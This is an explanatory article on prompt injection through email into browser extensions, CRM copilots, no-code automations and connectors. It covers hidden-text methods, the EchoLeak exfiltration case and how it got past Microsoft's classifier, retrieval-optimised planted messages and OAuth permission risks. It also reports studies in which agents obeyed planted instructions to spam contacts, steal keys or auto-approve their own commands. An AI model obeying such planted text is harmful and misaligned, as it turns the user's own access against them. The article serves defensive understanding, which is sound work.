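# Prompt injection through email in third-party tools: browser extensions, CRM copilots and no-code automations

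## How text in an email becomes an instruction to software

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply, as ChatGPT does. The attacker writes instructions into something the model will process, and the model follows them instead of, or as well as, its operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in content that the model processes on someone else's behalf, such as a web page, a shared document or an email, without ever using the software themselves.

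Email is unusually open to prompt injection because anyone who knows an address can send text to its mailbox, and many products now pass that text to a model. The best-known cases involve assistants that large vendors such as Microsoft build into their own mail services. The same messages also reach mail-reading tools, which are third-party products that pass email content to a model. These include browser extensions, sales software and automations that start when a message arrives.

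### From the mailbox to the model

Suppose someone asks such a tool to summarise the morning's mail, which includes a message from a stranger. An email contains headers, usually a plain-text version of the body, usually a second version in HTML (the markup language of web pages), and sometimes attachments. The recipient's mail program displays the HTML version. The tool instead extracts text from the underlying data by rules its developers chose, so the text it works with can differ from the text on the person's screen.

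Next, the software assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one response. This typically includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the extracted text of the emails. Some tools include every recent message. Others search the mailbox for passages that resemble the user's question and add only those, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that this retrieval step gives attackers a way in, because whatever it fetches influences the output. A stranger's message can sit untouched for weeks, then enter the context when the user asks about something unrelated.

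The model then receives a single sequence of text. Developers can put labels around the email text and tell the model to treat everything inside them as data, but the labels and the instruction are part of the same sequence, and nothing forces the model to follow them. The UK National Cyber Security Centre says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

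Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a much older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection because a database can accept commands and data through separate channels and will never run what arrives as data. A language model receives both through the same channel. For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection flaws and should work on limiting the damage, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

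How much damage a planted sentence can do depends on what the software does with the model's response. A plain summariser displays it on a screen. Many products also let the model issue tool calls, which are requests for the software to do something, such as search mail or send a message. A product in which the model chooses which tool calls to make is an agent. The software, not the model, carries out each request, using whatever access the account holder granted it. The same planted sentence might therefore produce a misleading line in one product's summary and an outgoing email in another.

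Prompt injection through email differs from direct prompt injection, phishing and malware. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model, such as a customer trying to coax a support chatbot into revealing its configuration. Ordinary phishing works on the human recipient, and it fails if that person does not read or believe the message. Malware is code that a computer executes, whereas an injected instruction is prose, so a scanner that looks for dangerous files or known bad links may miss it. Most of the real emails described below combine several of these techniques.

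### Hidden text, and why an attacker can do without it

Hidden text is text in an email that software reads but the recipient does not see. The simplest way to hide text is to style it with HTML, which lets the sender set its size and colour. A paragraph in zero-size type, or in white on a white background, is invisible on screen but still in the message's data. The sender can also put text in HTML comments, which are notes in the source code that mail programs never display.

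Other methods use special characters or encodings. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every letter and symbol, includes zero-width characters, which take up no space. It also has a largely obsolete block of "tag" characters, invisible versions of the ordinary keyboard characters that can spell out a whole sentence without displaying anything. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* describes how an assistant that receives the raw text can decode such a sentence. Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, leaves the content visible but unreadable to most people.

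A sender can also hide an injection by putting different text in the HTML and plain-text versions of an email's body. Daniel Rapp of Proofpoint, which sells email security, told IEEE Spectrum that in recent attacks the two versions were completely different, and the injection was in the plain-text version, which the mail program never showed.

None of this is certain to work. Writing for the security firm Malwarebytes, Arntz (2026) notes in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that whether concealed content reaches the model depends on how the tool extracts and prepares the email. A tool that passes on the HTML source will include the comments. A tool that strips out the markup will usually lose the comments but keep the white-on-white paragraph, without the colour setting that would have shown that it was hidden.

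An attacker also does not need to hide the instruction. People leave much of their mail unopened, and a visible instruction in an unopened message reaches the model just as well as an invisible one. Arntz describes a person who ignores a suspicious email, then asks for a summary of the inbox and receives the email's request as a recommendation from a tool they trust. Visible wording can even disguise an attack better than invisible text does, as the most closely documented case shows.

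### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers an employee's questions by searching that employee's mail, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of a company that sells protection for AI applications, reported to Microsoft that one email from an outside sender could make Copilot leak internal data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Labs' own account of the finding.

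Microsoft ran a classifier meant to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by wording alone, writing the email as guidance for the employee who received it and never mentioning AI or Copilot. They also made the email long, divided it into sections on subjects that staff ask about, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions under each heading. Retrieval systems tend to split long messages into pieces and compare each piece with the user's question, so an email built this way comes up for many different questions.

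When the employee asked about one of those subjects, the email's text entered Copilot's context alongside internal material. The email contained an instruction to put the most sensitive information from that context into the web address of an image. The chat window loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the researchers' server through a Microsoft service on Copilot's list of approved addresses. The email also contained an instruction to its supposed reader never to mention the email, which kept it out of the sources Copilot cited.

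The researchers who found the attack called it "zero-click". The victim did not have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to use Copilot. Reddy and Gujral's description assumes an employee who uses it at least occasionally in normal work. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, disclosed it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers against a live commercial product, with no known victims.

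Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first practical attack on an application of this kind. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison's commentary on the disclosure, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The real advance seems to be that the victim no longer has to click anything. A small vendor's extension can have the same underlying design, in which a stranger's text and private data share a context and the output has some route to the outside, but without Microsoft's classifier to screen what comes in.

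### What attackers have put in real mail

Criminals send emails containing text meant for AI systems. In most published samples, the text is aimed at the security software that decides whether to deliver the message, rather than at the recipient's assistant. Nearly all reports of such emails come from companies that sell email security, which see a lot of mail but also have a product to promote.

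An early example, dated 6 September 2025, is a fake Booking.com invoice found by StrongestLayer, one such company. It contained hidden instructions for a language model to classify the message as harmless, along with a ready-made low-risk assessment. The attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. In June 2026, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) described a password-stealing campaign whose emails had a long blank space after the visible lure. Small grey text below the space imitated browser data and then an AI's first-person statement of policy. Scholten and Filar work for Sublime Security, whose product flagged the messages. They infer that the text was meant to evade AI-based detection, but allow that parts of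 it might have served as a tracking marker.

Sublime more often finds phishing emails padded with hidden filler. *Prompt injection attacks don’t look like what you’re seeing in social media* (Bertiger and Wescott, May 2026) analyses two such emails, whose filler was the small print of an Adidas newsletter in zero-size type and a passage from an online romance novel in nearly the same colour as its background. The senders apparently hoped the harmless text would lead a classifier to let the messages through. Sublime's product caught both. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases in the week of the interview, and said of the tactic, "We did not see it work".

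Sublime classifies this as indirect prompt injection, which stretches the term because the filler contains no instruction. It tries to influence a judgement the software was going to make anyway, much as spammers did with older filters long before language models. The better-known form of injection, with an explicit command to the model, accounted for less than 1% of what Bertiger and Wescott saw, though they do not give the total behind that percentage. They regarded attacks on agents that manage a mailbox as mostly proof of concept.

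Published counts of hidden text in email can include many messages that contain no prompt injection. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reported in July that Barracuda, another email security vendor, had counted more than a million phishing messages with hidden benign text. At Microsoft, a detector for invisible tag characters began firing heavily in February 2026, but analysts sampled the flagged messages and found no instructions to any assistant. According to ITPro, the senders had put the characters inside financial keywords so that words like "funding" would no longer match a filter's word list, and this pattern made up roughly 96% of the flagged volume.

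A campaign that Barracuda described on 7 October 2026 is closer to the risk faced by people who let a tool read their mail. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the sample looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past reputation filters. It contained a password-protected attachment for the human reader, with the password in the message, and hidden instructions that could make an AI assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden block that told the summarising model to add a false priority task to change a vendor's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the published account does not identify any assistant that followed the instructions or anyone who lost money as a result.

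### Counting injections outside the mailbox

The broadest measurement so far concerns the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections, looked for them in every page and in the headers that servers send with pages, and added matches from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Because a tutorial on prompt injection contains the same phrases as an attack, reviewers checked the 31,206 matches, grouping those that shared a pattern and examining them one by one where doubt remained. They confirmed 15,387 instances of prompt injection on 11,722 pages.

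Few of these were attempts at theft, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt whatever was reading the page, often by making it produce random or endless output. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were traps to reveal automated visitors. About 70% of all instances were in parts of the page that browsers don't display.

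The study examined public web pages and server responses, not email. According to the study, its crawl may underrepresent web content behind a login, and its count is a lower bound because a phrase search misses unfamiliar wording, other languages and text inside images. The rate would be a poor guide to mailboxes in any case. In the Common Crawl portion, injections turned up on roughly eight web addresses in a million. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports hidden injections in 2,030 of 196,682 job applicants' résumés, about 1%, using a detector that was right about 86% of the time when it flagged a file. The methods differ, but a gap of more than a thousandfold suggests that prevalence depends heavily on who is writing and what they stand to gain.

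One part of the web study is relevant to mail-reading tools. Khodayari and colleagues took pages containing 100 of the injections they had found and asked 13 models to summarize each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when the page was plain text and 1.1% when it was HTML. The researchers attribute the difference to markup, which preserves the signs that a passage was hidden, whereas plain text makes the passage look like ordinary content. Errors may also explain part of the difference, because about a fifth of the HTML runs ended in errors, which the researchers attribute to pages too long for some of the models.

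Small models given plain text did worst, at 8%. Most of the injections were crude and generic, so the percentages are weak evidence of how models would handle a message as carefully written as EchoLeak's. The test also measured only what the models wrote and involved no tool calls. In six runs, the model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

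## Which third-party tools read email, and what text reaches the model

A product can read email even if it is not sold as an email tool. A sidebar that summarises web pages reads email when its user opens webmail, and a sales database does so when its AI assistant summarises a customer's correspondence. *Productivity Agents*, published by Straiker, which sells protection for AI agents, groups such products by function. Sorting them by how they get the text is more useful for tracing a planted instruction, because that largely determines which version of a message the model receives and whether a person has to act first.

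Third-party software was reading people's email long before it included language models. In *App developers have been reading your Gmail, and it's alarmingly common*, Domanski described developers reading the mail of people who had accepted a permission notice, and noted that Microsoft and Yahoo also allowed this.

### How many people have given a tool their mail

Figures are scarce, but a 2026 survey report on consumer AI found that 36% of consumers had given AI agents access to their email, compared with 27% for calendars and 20% for financial accounts, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. The report comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, the maker of Claude, so the firm has an interest in showing that people are adopting such products.

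TechRadar does not state whether the 36% refers to all adults or only to people who already use agents. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 7,675 people in which only 8% of US adults used agentic AI. If Menlo's percentage covers only users, and both surveys meant the same thing by an agent, then about 3% of US adults, rather than 36%, have given one access to their email. The previous edition, *2025: The State of Consumer AI* (Carolan, Martin and colleagues, 2025), used a nationally representative sample of 5,031 US adults, surveyed with the polling firm Morning Consult. If the 2026 edition used a similar sample, the uncertainty about which group the 36% describes is a bigger problem than the sampling.

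National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* cites other surveys suggesting that people are reluctant to let agents read their email. Consumer surveys are a poor guide to tools that an employer installs, because someone whose company copies the sales team's mail into a database may not know that a model reads it.

### Five routes from the mailbox to the model

The table shows what each route makes available. A particular product may pass on less.

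| Route | Typical products | Who sets it up | When it reads | What can reach the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open page in the browser | Browser extensions and sidebars | Usually the individual user | Mostly on request, with a message open | Text on the page, including white or tiny type, and any open part of the thread; seldom attachments |
| Mail provider's programming interface | AI mail clients, inbox add-ons | The user, or an administrator for many users | On request or in the background | HTML and plain-text versions, headers, quoted thread, attachments |
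| Copies sent to another system | CRM mail sync, helpdesks, forwarding rules | Usually an administrator or team manager | Copying happens in the background; the model may read the copy much later | Whatever the other system keeps, often cleaned-up text |
| New-mail event | No-code automations | Whoever builds the workflow | In the background, for every matching message | The fields the builder selected |
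| Connector | General-purpose AI assistants | The user or an administrator | When the assistant searches the mailbox | Whole messages or extracts, depending on the connector |

A browser extension adds a script to the pages its user opens and copies text from them, so it can read email without any arrangement with the mail provider. Many extensions do this. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) analysed 5,551 AI-themed extensions launched between January and mid-September that year.

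The best evidence on what AI browser assistants collect is an academic audit, *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025). Vekaria, Canino and colleagues recorded the network traffic of ten popular assistants for Chrome. They visited 20 websites with each assistant, including Gmail and nine other sites with private content, then asked it to summarize the page and answer a follow-up question. Several assistants collected the full email thread, including the addresses in it. Nine of the ten sent requests through the developer's own server rather than directly from the browser to a model.

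Different assistants could take very different input from the same page. Harpa copied the full page on all 20 sites, whereas TinaMind appeared to copy only what was visible in the window. Perplexity's extension sent the page's address to a server, which tried to fetch the page itself. That fails for a mailbox because the server isn't logged in. All ten assistants collected data only when the user was interacting with them, although some treated an ordinary web search as a request. Two kept the conversation going when the user moved to another page, so an email's text could stay in the context after the user left the mailbox. These products change often, so the audit is better evidence of how much they vary than of what any one of them does today.

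The text an extension reads can also differ from what the user sees. Depending on the method a script uses to read the page, it can skip or include elements marked as not displayed. Either method returns white text on a white background. Webmail services usually clean up a message's HTML before displaying it, which tends to remove comments but leaves many styling tricks.

An AI mail client usually gets messages through the mail provider's application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program request data from another. Once the account holder grants access, the client can fetch mail even when no window is open. It can get the message as the server stores it, and the developer decides which parts to pass to the model.

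Nylas, which sells developers a single API for mailboxes at many providers, publishes sample code for an agent that sorts email. The code requests up to 20 recent unread messages and places each body between labels that mark it as untrusted. It does not remove hidden text. Nylas tells developers that the labels will not stop a determined attacker and that white-on-white text sometimes gets past such defences.

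Meeting assistants, which join calls and take notes, can also receive a stranger's text through calendar invitations. They read the user's calendar to find out which calls to join, and the organiser can write anything in an invitation's title and description. Some calendars add invitations automatically, so if the assistant passes the description to its model, the text can reach the model even if the user never opened the email that delivered it.

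Some tools give the model a copy of an email stored outside the mailbox. CRM mail sync saves a customer's messages in that customer's record, a helpdesk turns mail to a support address into tickets, and a forwarding rule can send copies to almost any other system. Deleting the original email may not remove planted text from the copy. The second system may also have converted the HTML to plain text, trimmed the quoted replies or stored the attachments separately.

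Some security filters also read email, either by receiving each message on its way to the mailbox or by using the provider's API. A filter that classifies mail with a model may examine the headers, the plain-text and HTML bodies, and the attachments, even in messages it then keeps out of the inbox. The fake Booking.com invoice described earlier contained text aimed at this kind of model. Such a model typically returns only a verdict, so a successful injection is more likely to let a phishing email through than to send data out.

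An email automation starts when a message arrives. Nylas offers developers a notification for each new message, and no-code services offer the same thing as a ready-made first step. The person building the workflow chooses which fields to put in the prompt, such as the subject, the sender and one version of the body, so two workflows in the same company can give the same model different text from the same email. An outsider can make the model run by sending an email, without anyone opening it or asking a question.

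A connector links a general-purpose assistant to an outside account. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* describes how ChatGPT's agent uses connectors to search calendars and email accounts. Some connectors use the Model Context Protocol, which New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes as a universal interface that lets agents find and connect to outside tools.

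Hidden text in an email can reach the model by this route. TechRadar reports that researchers at Salt Labs, part of a company that sells security products, sent a hidden instruction to a Gmail account linked to the AI agent Manus. The agent read the instruction and warned that it was malicious.

A single product can read email by several routes. An agent that controls a browser can read the open page much as an extension does, and it may also have a connector to the mailbox. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes ordinary users letting agents such as OpenAI's Codex control their browsers and manage their calendars. The reporter's own agents triage her email.

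Quoted text is a problem however a tool gets the email. When an employee replies to a stranger, the reply often includes the stranger's message underneath. A tool that ignores mail from outside the company may still pass that text to the model, because the latest sender is a colleague. Trimming quoted replies reduces the problem, but detecting where the quotation starts involves guesswork, and a forwarded message may consist entirely of quoted text.

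### When the message first has to win a search

When a tool searches the mailbox, a planted instruction can affect the model only if the search retrieves the message that contains it. Many experiments skip this step, for example by having the user ask about the latest email. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested the retrieval step directly in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*.

They studied search based on an embedding model, which converts a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar vectors. The system compares the vector of the user's question, *q*, with the vector of each stored message, *m*, usually by cosine similarity:

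sim(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*m*‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system then passes the *K* highest-scoring messages to the model. Chang and colleagues set *K* to 5, so a planted message reached the model if at most four others scored higher.

One study used 11 public collections of documents, ranging from about 26,000 documents to 8.8 million. For each of 100 questions per collection, it planted one text and checked whether that text appeared in the top five results. A bare command to give a fixed answer never reached the top five. Putting a copy of the user's question before the command helped, but on one collection this worked only about 20% of the time.

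The researchers then used a program to find a better opening. It generated short strings of tokens (words or fragments of words), scored each by how close it brought the planted text to the question, and then generated more strings like the best ones. The method needs access only to the embedding model, not to the mailbox. Five to ten tokens gave near-perfect results on seven of the collections. On two harder ones, about 15 tokens typically brought the rate above 80%. With OpenAI's embedding model, preparing one string cost $0.21.

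The attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the question, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. In the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of about 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. In a mailbox, a question that many messages answer closely would therefore be harder to hijack than one that few messages address.

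Chang and colleagues ran a test on real correspondence from the Enron corpus, a public archive of email from the collapsed energy company. They chose a user with more than 50 sent and received messages, had a model write ten questions based on that history, and planted one message for each question. An agent running on GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini could search the mail, send messages, look up contacts and run code.

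When the planted email included both the optimised string and the user's question, it reached the top five in at least 98% of trials. Whether the attack then succeeded depended on the model and the task. An instruction to send a phishing link to every contact succeeded in 98% of trials with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4o-mini. An instruction to run a script that stole login keys succeeded in 2% of trials with GPT-4o and 22% with GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4o figure for stealing keys rose to 80% with a team of cooperating agents and planted text adapted to them.

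The search step may be less of an obstacle than the first experiment suggests. In the Enron test, a message that copied the user's question ranked in the top five every time for three of the four single-agent tasks. The bare command that was never retrieved was also unrelated to anything users were asking about. An email about travel expenses tends to match questions about travel expenses without any optimisation, which is how EchoLeak's long message worked.

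An attacker still has to guess roughly what the user will ask and, if using an optimised string, which embedding model the tool runs. Strings built for one small model reached the top five results only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine embeddings with other kinds of search or use a second model to reorder the results, and they acknowledge that either might weaken the attack. The GPT-4o models are also well behind the current generation, so the rates at which they obeyed injected instructions are a weaker guide to today's products than the retrieval results are.

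With many mail-reading tools, a new message needs no particular wording to reach the model. Nylas's sample code selects messages by date and read status, and an automation may process everything that arrives.

### One message, four readers

Suppose a furniture company publishes a sales address, and four tools read the email sent to it. A stranger writes to ask the price of 500 office chairs. The HTML version of the email contains the enquiry, followed by an instruction in white type for any AI system to treat the sender as an approved customer. The plain-text version contains only the enquiry.

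A no-code automation runs first. Its builder selected the plain-text body, so the model receives a normal enquiry and adds it to a list of leads. The prompt would have included the hidden paragraph if the builder had selected the HTML body, or if the automation service had ignored the sender's plain-text version and made its own from the HTML.

The CRM system also copies the message, removing the markup before saving the text to a new customer record. The white paragraph becomes ordinary text that a salesperson reading the record could now notice. If nobody does, the CRM copilot's model receives it when someone asks for a summary of the account, perhaps weeks later.

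A browser extension does nothing until a salesperson opens the email in webmail and asks for a summary. It then copies the text on the page, including the paragraph in white text. An extension that copies only the part of the page in the window will miss that paragraph if it is further down.

Finally, a manager has connected a general-purpose assistant to the mailbox. The assistant will probably retrieve the email when asked about chair orders, but probably not when asked about unpaid invoices. Even if the search finds the email, a connector that returns only the opening lines won't pass the hidden paragraph to the model.

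As written, the message could reach three of the four models, but on different days and only if people ask the right questions. The sender could also reach the automation by putting the instruction in both versions of the body or working it into the visible enquiry. Differences in text extraction are therefore a weak defence against a sender who plans for them.

Models may respond differently to the same text. In the Enron test, the same instruction to run a script worked about ten times as often on GPT-4o-mini as on GPT-4o. Chang and colleagues also had to adapt their planted text when they moved from a single agent to a team of agents, which suggests wording that works in one system may need changes for another.

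Different tool names are less of an obstacle to an attacker than missing functions. An agent's model typically receives a list of available tool calls with descriptions, so the attacker can describe the desired result in ordinary language without knowing what any product calls its functions. If the CRM copilot can edit records, it might change the customer's status, but the extension in this example can only display a false statement, and the automation can only write one into its list.

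One email can therefore affect all four tools, though it is unlikely to affect each in the same way, and the attacker doesn't need it to. Suppose, for example, that the instruction reaches all four models and each has an independent one-in-four chance of following it. At least one model would follow it in about 68% of messages, and all four would in about one in 256.

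## What permissions let an injected instruction reach

Each tool acts with the permissions that the furniture company's staff accepted long before the chair enquiry arrived, so whether the paragraph planted in that email harms the company depends heavily on those permissions.

For an injected instruction to do damage without further help from a person, five things have to be true:

1. An outsider can put text in the mailbox.
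2. The tool passes that text to a model.
3. The model sometimes obeys instructions in the text.
4. The tool has rights that the outsider lacks, such as reading private mail.
5. The result can leave the tool or change something.

If any of the five is false, the attack fails. The first two are hard to avoid, because anyone can send an email and a mail-reading tool has to pass email to a model. Developers have put much effort into the third, by training models to ignore planted instructions or by screening text before the model receives it. Willison, in his series *Prompt injection* (2025), describes how Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost every attack. By trying repeatedly and adjusting their wording, the researchers got past most of them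 more than 90% of the time.

That result is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because someone emailing an unfamiliar company usually can't see how its software responded. But an attacker can often buy the same product and practise on it. The tool's permissions and its ways of sending data out depend much less on how a model responds, and an administrator can often inspect and change them.

The five conditions also help assess two common reassurances about these tools. "It only reads" and "The user approves every action" both imply that nothing can leave or change. A tool with read-only access to a mailbox can still display an image or a link in its answer, and in EchoLeak, data left through an image. User approval works as a safeguard only if the person sees exactly what the tool is about to do and checks it.

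A vendor's security certification does not rule out any of the five. These certifications mostly cover how a company manages its staff, servers and stored data. A vendor can do all of that well and still pass a stranger's text to a model that can send mail.

An injected instruction can cost a company money even if the tool can only display text. It could make a summary falsely present an invoice as urgent, and the reader might then pay it.

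### What people grant when they connect a mailbox

Tools that connect to Google or Microsoft accounts generally use OAuth, a standard that lets an account holder give an application limited access without sharing a password. The account holder signs in, sees the requested scopes, and accepts. The provider then issues a token, a string of characters that the application sends with each request.

Some Gmail scopes allow more than their names suggest. According to Google's documentation, `gmail.modify` lets an application read, compose and send mail, and do nearly everything else except permanently delete messages. A tool that needs this scope to archive newsletters can also send messages. `gmail.compose` covers both drafting and sending, so Gmail has no scope for drafting alone.

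Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for data in Microsoft 365, separates permission to edit mail from permission to send it. An application with `Mail.ReadWrite` can create, edit and delete messages but needs `Mail.Send` to send one. `Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite`, which also allows editing messages that are not drafts, likewise excludes sending.

| What the tool can do | Gmail | Microsoft Graph |
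|---|---|---|
| Read messages | `gmail.readonly` | `Mail.Read` |
| Write drafts but not send them | No such scope | `Mail.ReadWrite` |
| Send messages | `gmail.send` | `Mail.Send` |
| Read, edit and send | `gmail.modify` | `Mail.ReadWrite` with `Mail.Send` |
| Change settings and filters | `gmail.settings.basic` | `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` |

The risk of granting access to mailbox settings is easy to overlook. Microsoft states that `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` does not include permission to send mail, but an application can use it to create inbox rules that forward incoming messages to another address. Microsoft 365 blocks automatic forwarding to external addresses by default, and Gmail forwards only to verified addresses. Even without forwarding, a new filter could hide a bank's warnings from the account holder.

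Google divides its scopes into non-sensitive, sensitive and restricted, and requires a security assessment of applications that store restricted data on servers or transmit it. These categories are a poor guide to injection risk. Permission to view only message headers and labels is restricted, but `gmail.send` is classed as sensitive, and a scope that lets a Gmail add-on manage drafts and send mail while the user interacts with it is non-sensitive. This ordering makes sense if the main worry is a vendor misusing people's correspondence. An attacker who has planted an instruction also cares about sending, because a tool that can send mail can send out whatever it can read.

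### Whose access the tool uses

A tool with a delegated permission acts for a signed-in user and cannot reach anything that user couldn't. With an application permission, it acts as itself, with no user signed in. In Microsoft's example of a permission to read all files, the delegated form lets an application read only the files the user can open, while the application form lets it read every file in the organisation.

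The difference is just as large for mail. *Azure Active Directory Graph*, a list from Quest, which sells administration software, describes the application version of `Mail.Read` as covering all mailboxes and the application version of `Mail.Send` as letting an application send mail as any user. With these permissions, an instruction in a message to a receptionist could in principle affect the finance director's mailbox. Only an administrator can grant application permissions, and Microsoft lets administrators limit an application to particular mailboxes.

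Delegated access can still be broad. Veryfront's *Microsoft Outlook* documents a connector that requests permission to read, write and send mail, to read and write calendars and shared mailboxes, and to keep its access over time. The connector can use a shared mailbox only if the signed-in user already has access to it, but this may exclude few mailboxes when the user is an assistant who manages several executives' mail.

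The `offline_access` permission adds no new kinds of data, but it lets a tool keep working while the user is away, including processing messages from strangers. Microsoft's ordinary access tokens expire after about an hour, and a longer-lived refresh token lets the application obtain new ones. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, the documentation for another mail connector, explains that without a refresh token users would have to sign in again about every hour, which would interrupt background synchronisation.

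Such access usually continues until someone withdraws it or the provider ends it. Nango, which sells software for managing these connections, lists several events that end a Google refresh token, including the user revoking access, an administrator restricting the service, and a password change if the token covers Gmail. Deleting an app from a phone is not on the list, and people who stop using a tool can easily leave its access in place.

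Browser extensions can bypass OAuth. An extension asks the browser for host permissions, which list the sites whose pages it may read and change, and then works inside the user's signed-in webmail session. Host permissions do not separate reading from writing, so an extension that can read the open message can generally also fill in a reply and press the send button. An extension that relies only on host permissions does not appear among the connected applications in the user's Google or Microsoft account, so the user cannot revoke its access there.

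No-code automations often run with the access of whoever built them, because the builder connects their own accounts and the service stores those connections for later runs. If a finance manager builds a workflow to file incoming invoices, a stranger's email can trigger it to run with the manager's access to spreadsheets and mail, without the stranger signing in and even if the manager is away.

These grants set an upper limit, but an injected instruction usually reaches less, because the model can request only the tool calls the developer offers it. A summariser might hold `gmail.modify` to archive newsletters, yet give its model no function for sending mail. An instruction to forward the inbox would then have no effect. But users can't confirm this from the consent screen. The developer can also add a send function later without asking for consent again, because the scope already covers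 it.

An agent can sometimes expand its own abilities. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises daily reports by the independent researcher Johann Rehberger, mostly about programming tools. In GitHub Copilot, an injected instruction could make the agent edit a settings file so that its later commands were approved automatically. In Amp, a similar edit could enable new commands. A mail-reading tool that can change its own configuration would have the same weakness.

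### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated source code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write in a system directory so that it could save usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing data was lost.

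Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) describe the drawbacks of some possible checks. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output outside the user's current directory, but people had good reasons to put it elsewhere. It could refuse to overwrite the billing file, but other files might be just as sensitive, and controlling access to them isn't a compiler's job. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own licence to write in the system directory.

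An email injection lets a stranger make requests that the tool can carry out with the account holder's permissions. This is harder to fix than the compiler problem in Hardy's "The Confused Deputy". The compiler received the file name as a separate input, so a better design could have checked whether the user was allowed to write to that file. A model receives the stranger's text and the user's request in one context, and its tool call carries no reliable record of which one prompted it.

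The mail provider can't distinguish an injected request from a legitimate one either, because it receives a valid token and a request that the scope permits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. Rehberger describes a particularly harmful sequence in which an injection creates a confused deputy and the software then runs the resulting tool call automatically.

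### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data. He argues that an attacker can easily steal the private data from a system that has all three.

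A mailbox contains both private data and untrusted content, so a tool that reads mail often has two of the three parts before its developer adds any features. Its safety then depends on the third part, whether data can get out. Willison says this is generally the easiest part to remove. He also points out that a vendor can close the gaps in its own product but can't protect someone who connects several products that together supply all three.

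In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extended the idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering stored data, such as a customer's record. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not run unsupervised, and a person or another reliable check must validate what it does.

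Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which a spam message instructs to collect the contents of the inbox and send them to the attacker. Any of three restrictions could prevent this. The bot could process mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. It could have no access to sensitive data or systems, for example by running in a test environment. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. A test environment is of little use to someone who wants help with real mail, so in practice the choice is between restricting whose mail the bot processes and restricting what it can send.

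Both tests assume that the model will sometimes obey planted text. They differ mainly in the damage they cover. The trifecta concerns stolen data. The Rule of Two also covers injections that may steal nothing, such as those that delete messages or change a supplier's bank details, and Willison welcomed it for that reason.

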